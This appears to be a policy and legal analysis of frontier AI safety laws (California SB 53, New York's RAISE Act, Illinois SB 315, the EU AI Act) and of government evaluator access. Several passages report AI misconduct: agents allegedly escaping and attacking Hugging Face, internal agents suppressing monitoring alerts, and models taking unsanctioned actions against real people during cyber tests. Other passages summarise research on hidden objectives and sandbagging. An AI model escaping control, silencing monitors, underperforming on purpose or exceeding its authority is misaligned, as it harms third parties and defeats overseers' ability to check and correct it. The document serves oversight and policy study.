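Suppose a developer earned $2 billion last year and used 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a new model. Its published framework says: "Before we release a frontier model, an outside team will spend two weeks testing whether it can carry out a cyberattack without human help. Our safety committee will review the results before it approves the release." In March, a rival is about to launch. The company gives the outside team five days and releases the model before the committee meets.

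California's attorney general would first check that the law covers the company. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its safety framework requirement applies to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This company exceeds both thresholds.

The clause must also concern "catastrophic risk", the only kind of risk a framework has to cover. This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A promise to test for autonomous cyberattacks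 plainly qualifies, but one about how a chatbot responds to teenagers probably doesn't, and would remain a matter for consumer law.

The attorney general then needs evidence. When the company releases the model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. If the company truthfully reports five days of outside testing, anyone can compare that with the two weeks in its framework. If it writes that the test went ahead as planned, the attorney general has a second claim, because SB 53 forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework. If it leaves the test out, the report may not meet the law's requirements. A subpoena or an employee could supply the date of the committee's meeting.

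The attorney general would then need to allege only that the company had a framework, that the clause applied to this release, and that the company didn't do what the clause required. The attorney general would not have to show that the company misled any customer, that customers cared about the test, or that the model hurt anyone, which would be the hardest points to win in a deception case over a safety promise. The severity of the breach still affects the size of the penalty.

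The company would still have defences. It might argue that earlier tests on an unfinished version counted towards the two weeks, or that it had not "deployed" the model at all, since SB 53 does not treat sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation as deployment. An honest mistake would be a weaker defence, because the law excuses a misleading statement made in good faith and on reasonable grounds but has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

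If the attorney general won, the court could impose a civil penalty, but SB 53 does not authorize it to order the company to run the missing test or withdraw the model.

### The three state laws

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act of 2025, as first passed, would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard set by the law rather than by the company. Before the act took effect, legislators replaced it with a version that repeats most of the wording of California's SB 53 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The amendment also adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

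Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. The bill, which the Illinois General Assembly lists as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same thresholds and the same list of topics for the framework.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
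| Model covered | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Developer covered | More than $500 million annual revenue | Same | Same |
| What to publish | Framework on ten topics; report with each new model | Same, but the framework must go into "detail" | Same as California, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Changing the framework | Yearly review; publish material changes and reasons within 30 days | Same | Same |
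| Who can sue over a breach | Attorney general only | Attorney general | Attorney general only |
| Check beyond the lawsuit | State reviews the law's definitions yearly | New office with power to make rules | Yearly independent audit |

The ten topics cover most of what companies already put in their frameworks. A developer must describe how it sets and tests capability thresholds, what safeguards follow, how it reviews them before release, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover the security of unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, outside standards and how it updates the framework. The last topic is the risk from models the company uses only internally, including models that evade its oversight, so a framework can bind a company before it releases anything.

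None of the three states sets a capability threshold, names a test or defines adequate safeguards. A company must describe its approach to outside testing, for example, but can choose to do very little of it. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), describes this part of the California and New York laws as a policy the company sets for itself, in contrast to the audit Illinois requires.

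A very thin framework could still be illegal. All three laws penalise a large developer for failing to publish a "compliant document", and a framework that skipped any of the ten topics would not comply. It is less clear whether writing "we decide case by case" counts as describing how a company approaches a topic. New York's attorney general would have the better argument that it doesn't, because the RAISE Act requires a description "in detail".

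New York's act is also enforced by a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can make rules to implement it. The office may consider requiring companies to report or publish more, including by sending it their frameworks. It can probably define how much detail is enough, but it seems unable to set its own safety standards, since the legislators mentioned only reporting and publication when they described what it could add. Large developers must also file a statement with the office listing their ownership and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state.

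Smaller developers face fewer requirements and weaker enforcement. Any company that trains a frontier model, whatever its revenue, must publish basic information about it and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk. But the penalty sections of the three laws apply only to large developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could train a model above the threshold without writing a framework, and the attorney general could not fine it under these laws for a misleading statement. California's legislators recognised in their findings that smaller companies might one day pose serious risks and that the state might then need further legislation.

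### Changing the framework

A company can weaken its framework at any time without a regulator's approval. It only has to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change.

The deadline may let a company release a model under a weakened framework before publishing the change. The company in the example could cut its two weeks of testing to five days on 1 March, release the model on 3 March and publish the change on 30 March. It would argue that it had followed the framework in force on the day of release. The attorney general could reply that the company had to comply with its published framework, which still promised two weeks. The statutes do not expressly settle the point, and no court has ruled on it. Legislators could settle it by providing that a weaker clause takes effect only when it is published. Companies could still correct mistakes in their frameworks.

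In the meantime, the duty to give reasons has some value because a justification is a public statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could sue if it is false. For example, a company that dropped a test because it took too long would risk a lawsuit if it wrote that the test had stopped being useful.

A company can also keep its demanding promises out of the legally binding document from the start. Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, did this by writing a separate compliance framework for the law and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. According to Gallagher, this framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Having two documents can be legitimate, because a company may want to try out ambitious rules without being fined when one turns out badly, and it might publish fewer policies if every one became binding.

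Anthropic could still be liable under SB 53 if it claimed to have followed the voluntary policy when it had not, because the law forbids false statements in any document about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The attorney general might also argue that the policy is itself a framework, since the law defines frameworks by their content and not by their title. Anthropic would answer that the law requires one framework and that the company has published one. Its answer looks stronger, because the penalty is for breaking the company's "own frontier AI framework", in the singular.

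### The European variant

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, and a company's safety framework serves as evidence that it has done so. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Signing the Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for those whose models carry systemic risk.

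A company that signs the safety chapter must write a framework and, within five business days of adopting it, give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. The company must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if the risk stays within that limit. None of the American states requires this much, although the company still sets the limit.

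A signatory that broke its framework would not automatically have broken the AI Act. The AI Office would have to show that the company had failed to assess or reduce systemic risk properly, and the broken framework would be good evidence of that. But a company gains little by writing a weak framework, because the act's duty applies whatever the framework contains. California's attorney general has an easier case to prove, but only against a company whose framework makes substantial commitments.

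Companies that do not sign the Code have the same legal duties and must show by other adequate means that they meet them. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested that these companies compare their own measures with the Code and explain the differences. It said they might receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about them. It also said it would focus on whether signatories kept to the Code, and might take their commitments into account when setting a fine.

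When the European Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove compliance on transparency and copyright in another way. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. In guidance on its new powers, the Commission reported that most relevant providers had signed the Code and were implementing it.

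Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. The AI Office still prefers "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and a provider discuss how to improve the provider's practices. It may use formal powers if the talks are not enough. The talks probably correct some problems faster than a lawsuit would, but they are private, so the public may not learn that a company departed from its framework and agreed to correct the problem.

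### Alleged breaches of SB 53

By mid-November 2026, more than ten months after SB 53 took effect, no publicly reported court case had accused a developer of breaking it. The most specific accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

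OpenAI defends the release by arguing that the framework's wording is ambiguous, and under SB 53 a judge could decide what the wording means. The judge might read an unclear clause against the company that drafted it, as courts often do with contracts. But the state would be seeking a penalty, and courts are reluctant to penalise a company for breaking an unclear rule. OpenAI could also dispute that the Preparedness Framework is the document SB 53 applies to. The Midas Project has a reasonable case on the text, but it would not be easy to win.

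California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI over a different matter. In September 2026 he was investigating the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He then subpoenaed the company as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, as the California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed suit in San Francisco on 16 November. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

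California claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, yet ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and one of 80 known incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts.

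OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with the attorney general's office. If other laboratories have the same problem, the state could be treating OpenAI unfairly, but that would not rebut the claim that OpenAI gave the public false assurances. No court has yet ruled on either side's account.

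Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press mentions a claim under SB 53, although the law requires frameworks to cover this kind of risk from models in internal use. The likely reason is that SB 53 provides only for a capped penalty, while Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful" business practice and lets the state use breaches of other statutes to prove one. SB 53's duties also apply in addition to those under other laws, so Bonta didn't have to choose between them.

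### Letting companies write the rules

Gallagher thinks these laws are badly designed, regardless of how attorneys general use them. She identifies three gaps in the law as of spring 2026: minimum standards for the content of frameworks are rare or weak, nobody independent verifies that a company followed its framework, and nothing prevents a company from weakening its framework. Illinois has since addressed verification by requiring audits. But an auditor can only compare a company's conduct with the rules the company wrote. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework, because it designed the framework to be easy to satisfy.

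xAI's MASK rule makes the difficulty concrete. An attorney general would find it easy to enforce, but xAI chose both the test and the limit. The company later released another model with a score of 49%, which Gallagher places just below the threshold. An attorney general with full access to xAI's records could not object to that score under SB 53, however worrying it might be.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who advised on the Carnegie report and now works at OpenAI, considers SB 53's lack of prescription arguably a strength. He argues that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. The laws' fixed threshold of 10^26 operations may illustrate his point, because it measures how much computing a developer used, and a later model could become dangerous with less. California anticipated this by requiring its Department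 of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but changing the number would still take an act of the legislature.

Ball's argument is persuasive about particular tests and scores, and Gallagher agrees that policymakers should probably not write those. But that doesn't mean companies should write them alone. In financial reporting, a private expert body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, sets the rules under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission, so companies don't write the standards their auditors check them against. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a comparable system for AI, in which the government would define the results it wants and license competing private bodies to work out the methods. Nobody has yet built such a system for frontier models. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so outside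 standards have some support within the industry.

A smaller change would leave the tests to the companies but require every framework to state in advance which result would stop a release, who makes that judgement and how much time outside evaluators will get. Legislators could write these requirements so that they would still apply when a test became outdated. Ziosi and colleagues treat how detailed frameworks must be as one of the choices that California still has to make in implementing SB 53. New York's office can address the same question by rule, and may do so sooner because it needs no new statute.

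### Federal preemption

Congress could override all of these state laws, because a valid federal statute displaces, or "preempts", state laws that conflict with it or that Congress meant to replace. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a federal agency could in principle free a supplier from part of the law by contract.

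Congress has so far declined to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill, according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who proposed the removal, said Congress should not block state protections until it had passed its own. Later that year President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety legislation, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order.

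The order's main argument, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, is that companies could face 50 different sets of rules and that start-ups would suffer most. This is a real concern for AI law in general, since state legislators were considering more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). But it is a weak argument against the framework duties, because they apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and are almost identical in the three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. A company could satisfy all three states with one framework if it were detailed enough for New York. The argument would become stronger if more states added their own requirements,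 as Illinois did with its audit.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws, but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. If Congress followed this recommendation, American developers could again treat their frameworks as voluntary, and regulators would have to rely on consumer and securities law. In September 2026, however, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general sent Congress a letter urging it to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately. Bonta has also opposed three federal attempts to stop the states from regulating AI.

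No federal law that follows the states' design was in force by November 2026. Goodwin reported in June that Congress had begun to debate a bipartisan bill on frontier AI. An earlier proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would instead require developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. Agreement on a federal version of the states' laws may take time. The think tank CSIS observes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that American states and foreign governments still disagree on key definitions and scope, and that such details have often held up legislation.

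Illinois has prepared for a federal law that doesn't override state laws. Its emergency management agency can designate federal rules as equivalent to the state's if they include independent audits, and developers may then follow the federal rules instead. A developer that chooses this option and breaks the federal rules also violates the Illinois act, so the state's attorney general could in effect enforce a federal standard. California and New York allow the same substitution only for incident reports. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Latham & Watkins expect that only a fuller federal framework, with audits, incident reporting and risk assessment, could qualify as equivalent in Illinois.

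## Evaluator access by voluntary agreement

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but none of these states requires developers to give evaluators access to their models. Government testers in Britain and the United States request access, and companies agree to it voluntarily, usually in a signed memorandum. A company can later reduce or withdraw that access without breaking any law on access.

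The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do most of the evaluations under voluntary agreements. Britain's AI minister said in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), that AISI had evaluated more than 30 models since November 2023. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The Trump administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

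### What an agreement covers

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. The new agreements brought the number of participating companies to five; Meta and Amazon were not among them. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, covers only some of the questions a tester would ask.

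| Question | What NIST announced |
|---|---|
| Which models? | Frontier models, with no rule on which versions count |
| When? | Before and after public release, with no minimum period |
| How deep? | No mention of weights or training records |
| With safeguards on or off? | Developers "frequently" supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Who tests? | CAISI and staff from other agencies, in classified settings if needed |
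| Who may publish? | No mention |
| What follows a bad result? | "Voluntary product improvements" |

The row on safeguards matters because a regulator needs test results both with and without them. Testing the protected model shows only whether the safeguards hold against the attacks the tester tried. Testing with the safeguards off shows what the model could do for someone who found a better attack or stole the weights. The word "frequently" means that CAISI doesn't always get the second kind of result.

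AISI's arrangements date from the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, when Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised it access to their latest models before release, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. Microsoft announced a further agreement with AISI in May 2026, alongside its American one, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. In a Commons debate that month, which Westminster Brief reproduces, a speaker for the government said that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed models.

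The right to publish can be the hardest term to get. The evaluator METR said in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR said it had not accepted this condition for any other report on its website. An evaluator may reasonably trade some control over publication for deeper access, but then readers cannot tell what the company asked it to leave out.

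### What deeper access reveals

Stephen Casper and twenty co-authors argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). A black-box tester trying to break a safeguard has to guess at wordings and check the model's responses. A tester with white-box access, which includes the model's weights, can calculate how small changes to the input affect the output and use this to find a wording that works. They can also train the model a little further to see whether this brings back a dangerous ability that the developer had only taught it to refuse to use. Finally, they can examine the model's internal activity for signs that its answers don't reflect what it has represented there.

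Casper and his co-authors also argued for access to documents, such as training methods and the company's own test results, which help outsiders decide where to look. Companies object that sharing weights risks theft. The paper argues that testers don't need a copy, because the developer can let them run these testing methods remotely through a restricted interface or on the developer's secured premises.

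Later experiments mostly support the argument. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, failed. Because the successful teams had both, the experiment can't show how much the weights alone contributed.

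AISI researchers and their collaborators set a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained some models to underperform on purpose, or sandbag, and another team tried to identify them. Black-box methods failed because a sandbagging model can closely imitate a weaker one. Methods that read the model's internal activity showed more promise but could also be fooled. Further training worked best at recovering the hidden abilities and needed only one correct demonstration of the task. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

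White-box access does not guarantee reliable results, and Rost's warning about models that recognise a test still applies to testers who have it. But a regulator who mainly wants to know the most a model can do should probably negotiate first for permission to train it further. This is a narrower request than asking for a copy of the weights, and the training can run on the developer's own machines.

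Companies have described what fuller access produced. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI says it gave AISI unreleased safeguards, versions of its models without some protections, and the reasoning of its automated misuse monitor. AISI responded with more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. The same month, Anthropic wrote that government testers had found a general method of getting past its safeguards, and that it had restructured them in response. Both companies chose what to disclose, so their accounts show what deep access can achieve but are not evidence of what testers usually get.

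### Why testers need time

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of a hundred. A tester who runs the task ten times has about a 90% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 runs, and one run of a long task can last hours. Testers also have to build tools that let the model perform at its best, and repeat their work if the developer changes the model before release.

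In an evaluation published in April 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The model completed the attack in three of them. At that rate, a tester with time for only two attempts would have had a roughly even chance of seeing no complete attack and reporting a considerably less capable model. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could successfully attack a well-protected company.

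Private evaluators have complained of too little time. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It wrote that its testing was relatively short and used only simple tools, and that it expected more effort to bring out higher performance. In the same period, OpenAI denied that faster testing was compromising safety. Both could be right, because METR was describing the limits of its own measurement and OpenAI was defending its whole process. A reader who saw only "tested by METR" in a launch announcement would not know about METR's caveats or OpenAI's response.

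### Refused access

In May 2024, months after the Bletchley promise, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was worried by Politico reports that AISI had been unable to get some models before release, according to Computer Weekly. Anthropic's Jack Clark had told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. The committee asked the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models. This is easy to do and needs no statute, but it works only on companies that mind the publicity.

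The clearest refusal came in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give AISI its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model.

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays a Politico report. An American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems first and had followed this policy with every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models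 from UK agency*.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. By 11 October the administration had reversed its position and companies could share models with AISI again, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph.

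The episode lasted only weeks, but AISI had no legal remedy during that time. Another Commons report had already warned of the danger in July, citing American restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as evidence that Britain might not be able to rely on its allies for such technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

### Who needs whom

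A company benefits from letting government testers in. In another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that AISI had found many vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic then fixed before release. CAISI and AISI employ specialists whom a company would struggle to hire, and CAISI can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers. Testing also gives a company credibility. When Microsoft signed its agreement, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, called rigorous testing essential to building trust.

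The institutes need the companies more than the companies need them. Without access to models, an institute would have nothing to test, and its staff would soon leave for industry, where they could earn far more. De Zoete credited AISI's access to "trusted relationships", and a director who must keep those relationships has a reason to soften a harsh report or accept a short deadline. Outsiders cannot easily detect the softening, because the harsher wording is never published.

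Some evidence counts against this worry. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported AISI's announcement in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. AISI changed its test procedures as a result, so the finding embarrassed AISI as well as the companies. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 the following month, but the American request is enough to explain that decision, and no public evidence connects it to the announcement. The pressure to be agreeable is better regarded as a weakness in the arrangement than as an observed problem.

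CAISI is also vulnerable to pressure from its own government. It has no permanent legal standing, and bills to grant it have not passed. The centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of director after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. A company in a political dispute with the White House, as Anthropic has been, might reasonably ask who will see its unreleased models and for what purpose.

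Better-drafted agreements could strengthen the institutes' position without a new law. An agreement could give an institute a minimum number of working days with the final version of a model, let it publish a summary that the company may check only for secrets, and require the company to give written reasons when it withholds a model. If the company advertised the agreement but did not follow it, consumer law might apply.

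### Researchers without an agreement

Most academics and independent researchers have no access agreement with an AI company. They use the public product, under terms of service that commonly forbid bypassing safeguards, which a safety test may involve. A researcher who gets a chatbot to produce bomb-making instructions in order to report the flaw looks the same to an automated filter as someone who wants to build a bomb. The company can close the researcher's account and might sue. In the United States, the researcher may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and copyright law's ban on circumventing technical protections.

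In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows disclosure rules and avoids harming users. Companies would also protect such researchers from losing their accounts, either by letting a trusted body such as a university vouch for them in advance or by offering an independent appeal. Protecting accounts may matter more in practice, since a suspension ends a project far sooner than a lawsuit would.

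The proposed safe harbour would protect only conduct that meets set conditions, which is a fairly good answer to the objection that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. One weakness is that companies would grant the safe harbour voluntarily and could withdraw it.

American officials have given researchers only partial protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the computer-fraud statute for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and it is unclear whether "security" covers a test for, say, racial bias. In October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI, largely because it thought the obstacles came more from companies' terms and account bans than from copyright law. Legislators could protect researchers who meet the conditions by making such terms unenforceable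 against them. Even then, researchers could test a model only after its release, and only with the access a customer has.

### What a British statute would add

AISI is a research organisation within a government department. It has no power to demand access to a model or order a company to delay a release. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, press reports said ministers were planning a bill that would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI.

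Pressure for binding AI regulation has grown since the summer. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which calls for a comprehensive AI law. The committee wants an oversight body "with teeth" that covers the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of another committee that the government was keeping the full range of interventions under consideration, without committing it to any of them.

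The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. It says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the company and the public tester disagree about a risk. It calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent verification of safety claims and pause dangerous training or deployment.

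Engineers at a company may speak more openly to AISI's researchers if AISI is separate from the regulator and cannot punish the company. The company would still have a reason to cooperate, because the regulator could penalise it for refusing. The separation would only help if the law also specified when AISI must share what it learns with the regulator, which might otherwise be the last to hear of a dangerous result.

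With such a law, a regulator could demand access to a specific version of a model by a fixed date, with its safeguards off and enough time to test it. A company that refused would be breaking the law regardless of what the test would have found, and AISI could publish a harsh report without risking its access to the company's next model. The law would also apply to companies that never promised anything.

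A law compelling access would be harder to enforce against a company with few staff or assets in Britain. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Britain could make access a condition of selling there, but a company might then launch late in Britain or not at all. Nor could a law have made Anthropic comfortable about defying the White House over Mythos 5.1. The European Union, which already has a power to compel access, has more bargaining power because its market is larger.

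The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has so far put diplomacy first. On 30 November he told MPs that humans must keep control of AI and announced a Cabinet committee on the subject and a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), AISI's directors had briefed him on the growing risks. One of his four proposed guardrails is that independent experts can check how developers manage risk. For now, he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

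## Evaluator access by legal order in the European Union

The European Union can already compel AI companies to give evaluators access, a power that British MPs want. The European Commission's AI Office can demand information from any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and the Commission can order the company to give evaluators access to the model. Both powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and a company that defies them risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. By early December the AI Office had sent several sets of questions, but nobody had reported an order for access.

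### From dialogue to evaluation

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the EU AI Office's powers as graduated. The office can ask for documents, then evaluate a model, then require the company to make changes. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before asking for documents or access.

| Step | When the AI Office can take it | What the company must do |
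|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Whenever it thinks talking first would help | Nothing, though refusing may bring a formal request sooner |
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs documents to check compliance | Answer accurately and completely by the deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Give testers the access specified, by the deadline |

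Under the legal text reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the dialogue may cover a company's internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. The AI Office can use it to find out which model versions and records exist, so that a later demand names the right ones. The office can also skip the dialogue if it suspects the company would only use it to stall.

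A request under Article 91 can cover the documents that the AI Act requires a company to keep and anything else the office needs to check compliance. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The office does not have to wait for a particular event before making a request, but a complaint from a business that built its product on the model, an incident report, or a tip from an employee could prompt one.

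Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. It may check compliance if the answers under Article 91 were insufficient, and it may investigate systemic risks at EU level without an earlier request. The second ground applies "in particular" after a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning from the scientific panel that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission appointed the panel's independent experts in June 2026. The AI Office can act without an alert and doesn't have to act when it receives one.

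On either ground, the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't need the board's consent. A company that has answered every question fully can argue that the office doesn't need to test for compliance. That argument fails against an investigation of systemic risk, but the office can open such an investigation only into a model that carries that risk.

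### What an access decision can demand

Article 92 gives few details about access beyond mentioning programming interfaces (APIs) and source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force about 10 August, provides the details. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the tools, the components of the model, the conditions and the time limit. It may also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection.

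The minimum capacity could determine whether a test is possible. If testers want to run a long task 300 times, and the model has to respond 200 times in each run, they need 60,000 responses. A company that allowed them 100 responses an hour would have given them access, but the test would take 25 days running continuously.

The regulation lists kinds of access that a decision may include:

- access through an API, as customers have;
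- internal access, up to every level that the company's own employees have;
- the source code;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the state of the system while testers interact with the model, which they may inspect and change.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. For instance, the Commission could easily justify demanding a model's weights if it suspected the model had a hidden dangerous ability, but it would struggle to justify demanding them to find out how a chatbot answers questions about elections.

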